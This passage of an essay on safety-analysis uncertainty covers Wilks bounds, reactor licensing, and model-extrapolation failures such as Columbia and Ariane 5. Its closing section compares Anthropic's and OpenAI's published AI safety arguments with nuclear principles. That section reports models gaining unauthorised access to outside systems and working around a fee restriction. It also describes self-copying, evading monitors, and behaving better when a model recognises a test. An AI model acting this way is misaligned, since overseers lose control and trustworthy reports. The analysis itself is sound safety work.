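A bound that depends on the single highest of 59 random results will vary from one set of runs to the next. Shockling, in *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, measured this variation with 2,725 peak temperatures from Westinghouse's licensing analyses. Treating them as the whole population, Shockling knew the true T₉₅, which was 1,771 °F. A computer then drew 10,000 random sets of each size and calculated a bound from each. Larger sets allow analysts to use a result below the highest and still have 95% confidence:

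| Runs | Result used as the bound | Average bound (°F) | Excess over true T₉₅ (°F) | Standard deviation (°F) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 59 | Highest | 1,921 | 150 | 101 |
| 124 | Third highest | 1,859 | 88 | 62 |
| 181 | Fifth highest | 1,839 | 68 | 46 |

In about 5% of cases the bound was below the true T₉₅, whatever the size of the set, but the shortfall was smaller with more runs. Shockling argues that regulators and operators should both want larger sets, because regulators worry about bounds that are too low and operators about bounds that are needlessly high. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, reached a similar conclusion for normally distributed results. The true 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, but the 59-run bound averaged 2.31 standard deviations above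 the mean. Taking the fourth-highest of 153 results as the bound lowered the average to 1.99, and they recommended this method for their own laboratory's safety analyses.

Because of this scatter, an analyst who dislikes one bound can draw another 59 sets of inputs and may get a lower one. Each bound has a 4.8% chance of falling below T₉₅. If the analyst reports the lowest of five bounds, the chance rises to 22%, and with ten it is 39%, although the report would still claim 95% confidence. This is why ONR warns its inspectors about rerun uncertainty analyses. Analysts can prevent the problem by fixing the number of runs and the starting point of the random-number generator in advance, and keeping every result. An analyst with enough computing time for ten sets of 59 runs can legitimately plan a single set of 590 and use the 21st-highest result, which will usually be well below the highest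 of 59.

More runs do not help if the code is wrong. The 95/95 statement is about what the code would calculate, and Shockling says engineers have to build in deliberate pessimism for the statement to cover the real plant too. Shockling tested random code errors with a standard deviation of 80 °F. These spread out the results and raised the bound, so confidence rose to 97% with 59 runs. Confidence also rises when a code consistently calculates temperatures that are too high.

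The dangerous case is a code that consistently underestimates temperatures. If it were always 80 °F too low, the calculated bound would have to exceed 1,851 °F to cover the true value. Assuming that the bounds in the table scatter roughly normally, a bound from 59 runs would fall short about a quarter of the time, and one from 181 runs more than half the time. The larger set does worse because its bound is closer to T₉₅, which leaves less accidental margin for the code's error.

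Analysts also use judgement to set the input ranges. If they mistakenly halved every range, the spread of the results would shrink by roughly half, and the 59 runs would not reveal the mistake. Engineers can use the same runs to find which inputs affect the answer most, and so where better measurements would be worth the cost, but only for inputs that are on the list.

### Fourteen teams and one reactor

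The international BEMUSE programme tested how much such judgements matter by having different teams analyse the same accidents between 2004 and 2010. Most teams used Wilks' formula. *Main Results of the OECD Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation* (Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues, 2011) reports the results.

The first accident was an experiment, test L2-5, which simulated a large pipe break at LOFT, a test facility with a small nuclear core. Ten teams chose their own uncertain inputs and calculated uncertainty bands for the test. Their upper bounds differed by up to 150 °C (270 °F) on the first temperature peak and 200 °C (360 °F) on the second. Nine of the ten bands contained the measured first peak, and the other was entirely above it. Nine also contained the measured second peak, but the other was entirely below it, which is the unsafe direction.

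The teams did worse at calculating when the accumulators would start to inject. Four of the ten upper bounds were earlier than the measured time. A sound upper bound would have had at most about a 5% chance of being too early, although the misses were not independent, since all the teams were calculating the same event. The measurements were also available beforehand, which made this an easier test than a blind prediction.

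The second accident the teams calculated was a large break at Zion, a closed plant in Illinois. Because the LOFT bands had differed so much, the organisers supplied a common list of input ranges, such as 5% either way for the power of the hottest rod and 20% for the gap between pellet and cladding. The teams' central estimates of the peak temperature still ranged from 1,673 to 1,927 °F. All the uncertainty bands overlapped, but only between 1,738 and 1,769 °F. Glaeser and colleagues attribute the narrow overlap partly to the differing central estimates and partly to three teams that varied only the inputs on the common list and left out the uncertainty in the code's own models. In *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis for a Nuclear Power Plant*, Reventos, Glaeser and colleagues (2011) add that the teams had divided the vessel into different meshes and followed the organisers' modelling advice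 to different degrees.

Glaeser and colleagues nevertheless consider the methods mature enough for licensing, while stressing that the quality of the result depends on the skill and experience of the users. A single team's 95/95 bound does not account for the team's choice of code or the way it uses that code. Whether the spread between upper bounds matters depends on the margin. A disagreement of 360 °F would not threaten the conclusion of the Westinghouse demonstration, which had a margin of 628 °F. It would matter a great deal for a plant whose operator had used the realistic method to raise power until the calculated bound was 100 °F below the limit.

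### When someone finds an error in the code

After the NRC accepts a calculation, 10 CFR 50.46 requires operators to estimate the effect of every change to the method and every error found in it. At least once a year, they must report those that affect the calculated peak cladding temperature. If the effect exceeds 50 °F, they must report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. The rule adds the sizes of successive changes, ignoring their direction. An error that raises the peak by 30 °F and a correction that lowers it by 25 °F count as 55 °F, even though the net change is only 5 °F. This makes sense because large errors in opposite directions are still evidence of an unreliable calculation. If the corrected result breaks a limit, the operator must propose immediate steps to comply.

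This duty covers errors in the calculation, but the limits themselves could also be wrong. In 2022 Ralph Meyer petitioned the NRC to replace the limits on temperature and oxidation with limits on the share of fuel rods that burst, 1% in a small break and 10% in a large one. Cladding can swell and burst well before it becomes brittle, and fuel that has been in the reactor a long time can crumble and spill through the opening. Meyer argued that the existing limits do not prevent this.

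The NRC denied the petition in July 2025. In *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025), it agreed that some fuel would probably spill in such an accident and that current analyses leave this out. But its studies predicted that, at the levels of fuel use it now allows, only 1 to 3% of the core's fuel would escape in a large break, which it considered too little to threaten cooling on a large scale. It found no evidence for Meyer's percentages and preferred to address the problem in a wider revision of its rules. The reply is reasonable for today's fuel, but the NRC itself accepts that spilled fuel could make cooling difficult if operators use fuel for longer, as they hope to. In that case, an accurate calculation of the cladding temperature would not be enough to show that the core stays coolable.

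### The 2026 proposal

The wider revision came after the president ordered the NRC in May 2025 to rewrite its regulations and concentrate on "credible, realistic risks". NRC (2026) announced the proposed rule on 1 July. It covers nearly every stage of a plant's life. It would also amend 10 CFR 50.46 and Appendix K to allow for new fuels, according to NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), slides for a public meeting.

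Draft guidance issued with the proposal sorts accidents by how often the event that starts them is likely to happen. Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) sets out the thresholds:

| Frequency of the starting event, per reactor per year | Required analysis |
| --- | --- |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Traditional conservative methods |
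| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Realistic conditions and best-estimate methods, with key uncertainties and cliff edges assessed |
| Below 1 in a million | None, unless another regulation requires it |

For the middle group, analysts could take credit for ordinary equipment that the starting event leaves intact, as well as for dedicated safety systems. The frequencies are upper 95% bounds, so operators could not put an event in a lower group on a central estimate alone. They could not rely on a clean record either, because by the 3/T rule from the first section, supporting the first threshold would take 30,000 reactor-years without the event, and supporting the second would take 3 million. Engineers would therefore have to calculate many of the frequencies, and an error in a calculation could remove an accident from the analysis altogether.

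The committee called the approach viable but warned that removing prescriptive requirements could introduce new weaknesses, and that the speed of the work could leave contradictions in the rules. It suggested adding limits on the consequences within each group, because the thresholds cover only frequency. It also questioned a statement in the guidance that a plant complying with the existing regulations automatically has enough independent layers of protection. That is true of the large water-cooled reactors for which the NRC wrote those regulations, but not obviously true of designs with new coolants and little operating history.

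The proposal would also change how the NRC checks the codes. Operators now need approval for many changes to a calculation method. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let them make such changes themselves if they had an approved programme of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. The committee explains that the NRC would then approve the process instead of each model, for models whose errors pose a low or medium risk. Codes would be easier to improve, but fewer outsiders would examine each version. CSAU, by contrast, ties its conclusions to one frozen version.

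The comment period ended on 31 August 2026, and in August the NRC estimated that it would publish the final rule in December. It has already announced two related changes. In October it issued a final rule that lets applicants for commercial reactors draw on earlier authorisations of demonstration reactors by the Departments of Energy and War. On 12 November it announced that the advisory committee's reviews would concentrate on new or safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

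New designs also have the least evidence for validation. The advisory committee expects the proposed arrangement to attract established vendors, because they have decades of operating experience and test data, but thinks developers of advanced reactors may find it hard to use. A new coolant may need its own heat-transfer formulas, ranked list of processes and test rigs at several scales before anyone can credibly estimate the uncertainty in the calculated temperature.

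## When a trusted model is used outside its range

The developer of a reactor with a new coolant can see that the old heat-transfer formulas may not apply. Engineers are more likely to miss the problem when the new use resembles the old one. In several well-documented accidents, engineers either did not notice that they were using a model outside its domain of validity or thought they had a good reason not to worry.

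### Columbia and the Crater program

In January 2003, a block of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds into the launch and hit the left wing. On 1 February the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died. During the flight, engineers had tried to calculate the damage, using a program called Crater for the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the program in detail.

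Crater consists of a single formula. Engineers wrote the original in 1966 for tiny meteoroids hitting Apollo spacecraft, and later adapted it to debris hitting tiles. The depth of the hole is

p = 0.0195 · (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ_P^0.27 · (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) · ρ_T^(1/6)),

where L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the debris, V is its speed at right angles to the tile, V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. The number 0.0195 is an empirical constant, so confidence in the formula depends on the tests behind it. Those tests used small projectiles and single tiles. Nobody tested larger pieces because engineers did not believe that any could hit the shuttle.

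| Variable | Validated range | Columbia analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Foam density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | Up to 810 | About 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2 | 6 |
| Volume (cubic inches) | Up to 3 | 1,200 |
| Type of tile | One | Two, one of them untested |

An engineer who checked only the first three rows would have found nothing wrong. The Board's best estimate of the foam's volume was 400 times the largest volume tested. The engineers were working with an estimate of 1,920 cubic inches, which was 640 times the largest volume tested.

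Crater calculated a hole deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result because the formula leaves out the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile, and because it had predicted more damage than occurred in small-scale tests. They therefore regarded Crater as conservative. But those tests established the direction of its error only for small debris, and the Board says that Crater's precision outside its validated limits is unknown. A model's bias can even reverse with size, as analysts found when they compared the reactor code in the previous section with small and full-scale experiments. Because the engineers expected Crater to overestimate damage, hardly any result could have alarmed them, since they could dismiss a deep hole as an overestimate and a shallow one would have been reassuring.

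The fatal damage was to the wing's leading edge, which was made of a different material. The engineers used a similar formula for it, calibrated in 1984 with cylinders of ice less than an inch wide. The formula predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and one of their scenarios had the foam hitting the edge at 21 degrees. They reasoned that foam is less dense than ice and concluded that the edge would survive. Some of them were uncomfortable with this, but nobody did further analysis.

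The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it for this analysis. The team wanted photographs of the wing, but managers cancelled the request. The title of a briefing slide described the test data as indicating "conservatism", and the comparison of the foam's volume (1,920 cubic inches) with that of the test pieces (3 cubic inches) appeared only in the last line. Managers had earlier argued for continuing to fly because foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights. By the 3/n rule, that record is consistent with a risk of up to 2.7% per flight, or one in 37. The manager who chaired the mission's management team called the argument "lousy" in an email during the flight.

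### Tacoma Narrows and the missing motion

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later in a wind of 42 miles per hour. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, had used deflection theory, which accounts for how a suspension bridge's cables and deck carry loads together. On a long, heavy span the weight keeps the cables taut, so the deck needs less stiffening. *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* (Griggs, 2022) describes how Moisseiff used the theory to replace a state engineer's $11 million design, which had trusses 25 feet deep, with a cheaper one with girders 8 feet deep. The girders' depth was 1/350 of the 2,800-foot span, and the distance between them was 1/72 of it.

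The three engineers who reviewed the design in 1938 had no time to check the stresses and said they had full confidence in Moisseiff. They saw no problem with the narrow deck, because under the theory only sideways bending in the wind limited how narrow it could be. They thought the span could be considerably longer. Another reviewer, T. L. Condron, recommended considering a wider deck but accepted that the design was probably sound.

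The official investigators, Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941), in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, agreed that the bridge could safely resist the static forces that designers usually considered, including wind. In their conclusions, which Griggs (2022) reprints, they attributed the collapse to oscillations. A simplified equation for the twisting of the deck shows why the static calculation gave no hint of this:

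Iθ″ + (c − w)θ′ + kθ = M.

Here θ is the angle of twist, θ′ and θ″ are its rate of change and acceleration, I is the deck's rotational inertia, k is its stiffness and M is the steady twisting force of the wind. The damping c takes energy out of the motion, while w represents the energy that the moving deck draws from the wind. In a static calculation θ′ and θ″ are zero, so only kθ = M remains. That equation can be accurate, but it omits c and w. As wind speed rises, so does w, and once it exceeds c, each twist is larger than the last. Stronger steel would have increased the static margin without changing c or w.

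Engineers call this torsional flutter. Many textbook writers blamed resonance instead, in which the wind pushes in time with the bridge's natural rhythm. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015) explain in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* that resonance would have peaked at a particular wind speed, but this amplification kept increasing as the wind strengthened. Engineers still disagree about some of the details.

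The bridge had been moving visibly since its construction. Moisseiff told the contractors not to worry, and motorists later watched oncoming cars disappear behind waves in the roadway. The owners commissioned model tests and tied the side spans to concrete anchors with cables, but the cables snapped in the first windstorm. Clark Eldridge, the state engineer whose design Moisseiff had replaced, told a newspaper that the bouncing was harmless. He was right about the up-and-down motion, which the bridge survived for four months, but that was poor evidence that it could survive twisting. On 7 November the deck began to twist, and it fell about an hour later.

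Wind had damaged suspension bridges before. According to *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history by Washington State's transportation department, early suspension bridges with light, flexible decks were vulnerable to wind, and a major one fell in 1889. Engineers responded by building stiffer, heavier bridges. These oscillated little, so a theory that ignored oscillation worked well until designers used it to justify slender decks again.

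### Ariane 5 and the old flight path

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after lift-off and broke up. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traced the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Its software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked.

One routine in this software aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running during the early part of the flight, so that controllers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it to avoid changing software that worked. The routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4's flight path the number stayed well below that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster,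 and the number exceeded the limit. The system responded to the error by shutting down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and failed in the same way at almost the same moment.

The developers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these three were physically limited or had a large margin. This prediction about the rocket's flight was right for Ariane 4. Nobody tested it against Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the system's specification.

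Testers had subjected the unit to harsher environmental conditions than expected on Ariane 5, but had never tested it with the new flight path. The Board says a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. In simulations of the whole flight, the project used software stand-ins instead of the real units. The Board saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the real units.

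Ariane 4 flights could not have revealed the problem in advance, as the Tacoma bridge's movement did, because the integer conversion works at 32,767 and fails just above it. More successful flights on Ariane 4's path would have added no evidence about Ariane 5's.

### The welded joints at Northridge

Steel-framed buildings survive earthquakes partly because their beams can bend and absorb energy without breaking away from the columns. From about 1970, US designers often welded the beam's top and bottom flanges to the column and bolted the vertical web between them. STRUCTURE magazine's *Welded Steel Moment Resisting Frames* says Popov and Stephen published tests in 1972 that supported using this joint. The joint became standard in the western United States before any building that used it had been through a strong earthquake. The SAC Joint Venture's *State of the Art Report on Connection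 Performance*, part of a federally funded study, says the Uniform Building Code prescribed the joint from 1985.

The Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles in January 1994. No modern steel building collapsed, but many joints had fractured at the welds, and much of the damage was hidden. SGH's *AISC 358* (2015) describes how an engineer inspecting a city hall removed a ceiling tile and a structural bolt fell on his head. He scraped the fireproofing off the joint above and found a fracture. Engineers then looked inside other buildings that had seemed undamaged and found many more fractures.

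The joints in the early tests were smaller than many in the buildings. The crack formula from the section on failure mechanisms suggests one reason this could matter. Stress intensity rises with the square root of the flaw's size. If a weld twice as thick contains a flaw twice as deep, its stress intensity is 41% higher at the same stress, and it breaks at 71% of the stress that would break the thinner weld.

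Size was one of several causes. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2014) reports that the five-year study, which included hundreds of laboratory tests, also identified the geometry of the joint. The 1972 tests may have been accurate for the laboratory specimens, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence for every beam and weld that designers later specified.

### Sleipner A, a failure of checking

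In August 1991, builders were lowering the hollow concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform into a Norwegian fjord to fit its deck. When the base was about 5 metres short of the planned depth, a wall failed and the base sank, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform*. The loss was about 700 million dollars.

This accident had a different cause. The builders intended to lower the base that far, and they had built other platforms of the same type. The wall failed at a tricell, a triangular space where three of the base's cylindrical cells met. The engineers had calculated the stresses there with NASTRAN, a widely used simulation code, but their mesh was too crude at that point. The research institute SINTEF found that the calculation underestimated the shear stresses by 47%, so the true stresses were about 1.9 times the calculated values. The walls had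 little spare strength to absorb the error, because a base with very thick walls would not float. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) attributes the loss to the combination of this error and badly arranged steel reinforcement inside the concrete.

The theory was adequate. When engineers repeated the analysis more carefully after the accident, they calculated that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 metres, and it had failed at 65. The builder also commissioned tests of eight full-scale sections, which confirmed the cause, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

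A mesh study or a hand calculation would probably have exposed the error beforehand. A wall under uniform water pressure passes half of the load to each end, so the shear there is half the pressure times the span. Ramsay Maunder Associates' *NBC Number 06* (2016), a training exercise for engineers, uses the tricell's shear as an example of a quantity they can estimate without the computer. Comparing the new use with the old range would have found nothing wrong, so an assessor needs to check the calculation as well.

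### Do designs fail because engineers stretch them?

Paul Sibly looked for a pattern in such failures in a 1977 thesis and published the findings that year with A. C. Walker. As the engineer Henry Petroski recounts in American Scientist (2004), Sibly studied four bridge collapses: the Dee (1847), the Tay (1879), Quebec (1907) and Tacoma Narrows (1940). Sibly and Walker concluded that the designers had provided the strength the accepted method required, but had unwittingly introduced "a new type of behaviour". After years of success, engineers had forgotten the method's limits and extended it beyond them. The collapses came about 30 years apart, which might be how long one generation of engineers takes to replace another.

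The explanation fits some of the four bridges better than others. It fits Tacoma Narrows well. The Dee Bridge was the longest of its type, and an inspector who disliked the design passed it because so many similar bridges seemed successful. Quebec would have had the longest cantilever span in the world, though the official inquiry also blamed disorganised design and construction. The explanation fits the Tay Bridge poorly, because none of its spans was longer than those engineers had built before, and its designer assumed barely a fifth of the wind force that may have struck it.

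The 30-year cycle is less convincing. Sibly and Walker chose a few failures from a long history, and their list does not include the suspension bridge that fell in 1889. With the collapse of a bridge at Milford Haven in 1970, the intervals are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. If collapses occurred at random with the same average spacing, the chance of four intervals in a row between 28 and 33 years would be about 1 in 75,000, but that calculation would be fair only if they had fixed the list of bridges and the range of intervals before looking at the dates. They conceded that the interval might be a coincidence.

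Predicting a failure is a better test of the pattern. In the early 1990s, Petroski used it to suggest that a major bridge would fail around 2000, most likely a cable-stayed one. By 2004 no completed cable-stayed bridge had failed catastrophically. Petroski instead counted two footbridges, in Paris and London, which the authorities closed because they swayed too much under crowds. Their designers had left out the sideways push of people walking, so they are good examples of a neglected effect. But they were a different type of bridge and neither collapsed, so they do not confirm the prediction.

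Inquiry reports are also a biased sample, because successful extrapolations don't lead to inquiries. The designers of the George Washington Bridge, which opened in 1931, used the same deflection theory to eliminate almost all stiffening of its deck, and the bridge still stands. Firth writes in *Learning from history* that when two steel box-girder bridges collapsed during construction in 1970, there were dozens of similar ones. Suppose that engineers had extrapolated from their methods on all four of Sibly's bridges and on 40 others that stood. The failure rate would be one in 11. If 400 others had stood, it would be one in 101. To show that extrapolation raises the risk, a researcher would also need the failure rate of ordinary designs. The inquiries can explain how an extrapolation can fail, but they provide neither failure rate.

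Joachim Scheer's book *Failed Bridges* supports the explanation with a larger collection of cases. Scheer writes that more detailed calculation would have prevented hardly any of the failures, and that most happened because engineers never considered some possibility or were plainly reckless (quoted in a 2010 review of the book by The Happy Pontist, a bridge engineer's blog). Sleipner A is an exception to this pattern. Scheer's collection also consists of failures, so it has the same selection problem.

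### How an assessor checks the range

An assessor can ask whether a particular extrapolation has support without knowing how often extrapolations fail. The assessor should first record the range of conditions that the tests covered, with the lowest and highest value of each variable. The record should include whatever the testers kept constant, such as the type of tile, because it may not appear in the formula. This information has to come from the test reports, since a program will often accept inputs that nobody has tested. The Ariane board wanted such a declaration of limits to be mandatory for every mission-critical device. The limits are straightforward to state for a formula like Crater's, and much harder to state for an AI model that accepts any text.

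The assessor then compares the new use with this record, one variable at a time. This comparison can miss a problem if it omits an important variable. Tacoma Narrows had only the third-longest span in the world, so it would have passed a check on length alone, but its ratio of width to span was unprecedented. The comparison can also miss an untested combination of variables. If engineers have tested a valve hot at low pressure and cold at high pressure, each variable may be within its range when the valve is hot at high pressure, but nobody has tested that condition.

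For every variable outside the range, the assessor asks which neglected effects grow with the change, and how fast. Suppose an effect adds 2% to the stress in the largest specimen tested, and grows with the square of size relative to everything else. In a structure five times as large, it adds 50%. An object's own weight is a classic example of an effect that grows with size. Doubling every dimension of a column makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the cross-section, so the stress from its weight doubles. Petroski (AISC, 2006) recalls Galileo's accounts of ships and obelisks that broke apart after builders scaled them up from smaller, successful ones.

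This question works only if someone thinks of the effect. Engineers can look for such effects in old failures, such as those of nineteenth-century suspension bridges, or ask people who know the model well. Columbia's engineers did not consult Boeing's more experienced Crater analysts in California, who had performed or supervised all such work until that flight.

If the new use is outside the range, the assessor should demand new tests or more margin. More margin is reasonable when the same mechanism will still govern and engineers can estimate how much worse it will get. Margin also protects against ordinary mistakes, and a safety factor of two on shear would have covered the error in Sleipner's stresses. But extra margin against one mechanism may not protect against another, so engineers need a test if the change could introduce new behaviour. For example, NASA certified the space shuttle's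 bolt catchers, which trap pieces of the explosive bolts that release the booster rockets, by extrapolating from similar but not identical hardware, according to the findings published by Spaceflight Now. The Columbia investigators had a few tested and found them weaker than required, although no accident had revealed the weakness.

Such tests can limit what engineers build. Jones and Ingraffea (2004) explain in *Weldment Component Test for Steel Moment Connections* that since the Northridge earthquake, US guidelines have required repeated-loading tests on full-scale joints. The tests are so expensive that designers have to choose from a small set of beam and column combinations that have already passed.

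## Comparing AI safety arguments with the engineering checklist

AI developers have no list of tested designs like the one for steel joints, because they build each new model to do things that earlier ones could not. But they publish arguments that their models are safe enough to use, and an assessor can compare these arguments with ONR's eight principles. In 2021, ONR commissioned a study of how its principles apply to machine learning.

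Much of what the developers Anthropic and OpenAI have published is about misalignment, in which an AI model pursues something other than what its developer intended.

### Anthropic's eight claims

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, AI models that automate AI research, and AI models that help with chemical or biological weapons. The argument about misalignment is the most formal. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as an AI model that hides a software weakness to help a later AI model, or one that copies itself to outside computers. It then defends eight claims, several of which rely on the first, "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning that an AI model probably could not evade oversight without leaving evidence. Other claims are that severe misalignment is very unlikely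 to pervade an AI model's behaviour unnoticed, and that the list of pathways is sufficient.

Anthropic supports these conclusions with four kinds of evidence:

- Capability tests measure what an AI model can do. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a later AI model, it could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. Anthropic holds this judgement "with some uncertainty".
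- Behavioural tests look for signs of misalignment.
- Monitoring covers how Anthropic's own staff use its AI models, and other safeguards block some actions outright.
- Experts judge which pathways matter and how much each result counts.

The claims use words such as "unlikely" and "low" where a reactor analysis would use numbers. Anthropic multiplies some of these likelihoods, for example the chance that a form of misalignment exists and the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. The product is 1% if "low" means 10% for each, but 0.01% if it means 1% for each.

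### OpenAI's barriers

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, concerns reinforcement learning, in which an AI model improves by trial and error. OpenAI wants developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. It aspires for these to be full safety cases, but acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

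In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards at three stages: research, use by staff, and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises them. An AI model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. During research, OpenAI trains models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) without live internet access, and has teams of its models try to escape. Monitors track everything its most capable research models do. Before staff use a model more widely, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. Outside testers also examine the most capable models.

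Most of this is evidence about the barriers around an AI model, whereas several of Anthropic's main claims are about the AI model itself.

### The two arguments against AV.1 to AV.8

| Principle | Counterpart in the AI arguments | Strength | What is absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AV.1 Theoretical models | Lists of pathways to harm | Weak | A predictive model of how the AI model behaves |
| AV.2 Calculation methods | Experts combine likelihoods expressed in words | Very weak | Equations, validation and a stated domain of validity |
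| AV.3 Use of data | Test results, records of use, experience with earlier AI models | Weak to moderate | Evidence that behaviour in tests matches behaviour in use |
| AV.4 Quality assurance | Safety reviews, checks on code changes, tests of monitors | Moderate | Proof that test environments are set up as intended |
| AV.5 Documentation | Long public reports and some outside reviews | Fairly strong | Reviewers with a right to all the evidence and to publish |
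| AV.6 Sensitivity studies | AI models deliberately trained to misbehave, attempted escapes | Moderate | A measure of distance from a cliff edge |
| AV.7 Data collection | Continuous monitoring and searches of past records | Strong in volume | A known rate at which monitors miss failures |
| AV.8 Update and review | New reports every few months, reviews before each stage | Fairly strong | A way to calculate how much a change alters the risk |

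The ratings are judgements about published arguments, and a developer's internal evidence may be better or worse.

### Documents, monitoring and revision

An outsider can follow much of Anthropic's reasoning from its documents. The nonprofit evaluator METR received an unredacted version of an earlier report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places. METR had less information when it reviewed the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based on the report alone. Unlike a nuclear operator overseen by ONR, Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions and METR changed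 none of its conclusions.

Developers also collect far more operating data than most engineers can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the environment connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what an AI model wrote and did. The search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found only while gathering material for METR. They contained the fourth incident, which was then about seven months old.

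Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but a search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about all four when it began, and they all came from tests built by one outside partner, so a different kind of incident might be harder to find.

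The arguments change in response to such findings. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less serious behaviour, such as working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. It says risk reports appear every three to six months, which would be frequent for a nuclear plant. However, the August report covers events only up to 15 July, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers that a long gap at the current pace.

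When a reactor operator corrects an error in a code, they can calculate how much the correction changes the predicted peak cladding temperature, for example a rise of 30 °F. An AI developer who trains a model further has no comparable way to calculate the effect and has to repeat the tests.

Quality assurance is harder to judge from outside. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Good management makes errors less likely, but the wrongly configured tests show why an assessor would also want someone to check each test's set-up before it runs.

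### Tests that may not resemble use

Anthropic has deliberately trained AI models to be misaligned and found their misbehaviour easy to detect. This resembles Knupp and Salari's trial of manufactured solutions on 21 coding errors. The AI experiments are weaker evidence, because nobody knows whether accidental misalignment looks like misalignment that researchers create on purpose. Anthropic infers from its experiments only that severe hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

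The report also acknowledges that AI models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in use. Materials engineers don't have this problem, because being tested doesn't change the stress at which a steel coupon breaks.

Another of Anthropic's arguments relies on its earlier AI models, which it trained in similar ways and in which it found no severe pervasive misalignment. Ariane 5's engineers reasoned similarly when they reused software that had worked on Ariane 4. Similarity is reasonable evidence if the differences don't affect the behaviour in question, but one limitation Anthropic lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Such a change would be a cliff edge, and neither company's argument includes a way to calculate where it would occur.

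### No theory and no stated limits

The lists of pathways are the nearest counterpart in AI safety arguments to a theoretical model. They describe how harm could follow from misbehaviour, but nobody can use them to calculate whether an AI model will misbehave. Like an engineer's list of failure mechanisms, they can also be incomplete. For example, Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic's three core dangers leave out cyberattacks.

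Reactor designers also face an endless variety of possible accidents. They limit the problem by choosing a worst event of each kind that the plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest something similar for AI but warn that it may be difficult to list enough events. Tsunamis can be ranked by height, and a plant that withstands a ten-metre wave will withstand a five-metre one. Requests to a chatbot cannot be ranked this way, so an assessor cannot draw up a table of tested and proposed conditions like the one for the Crater program.

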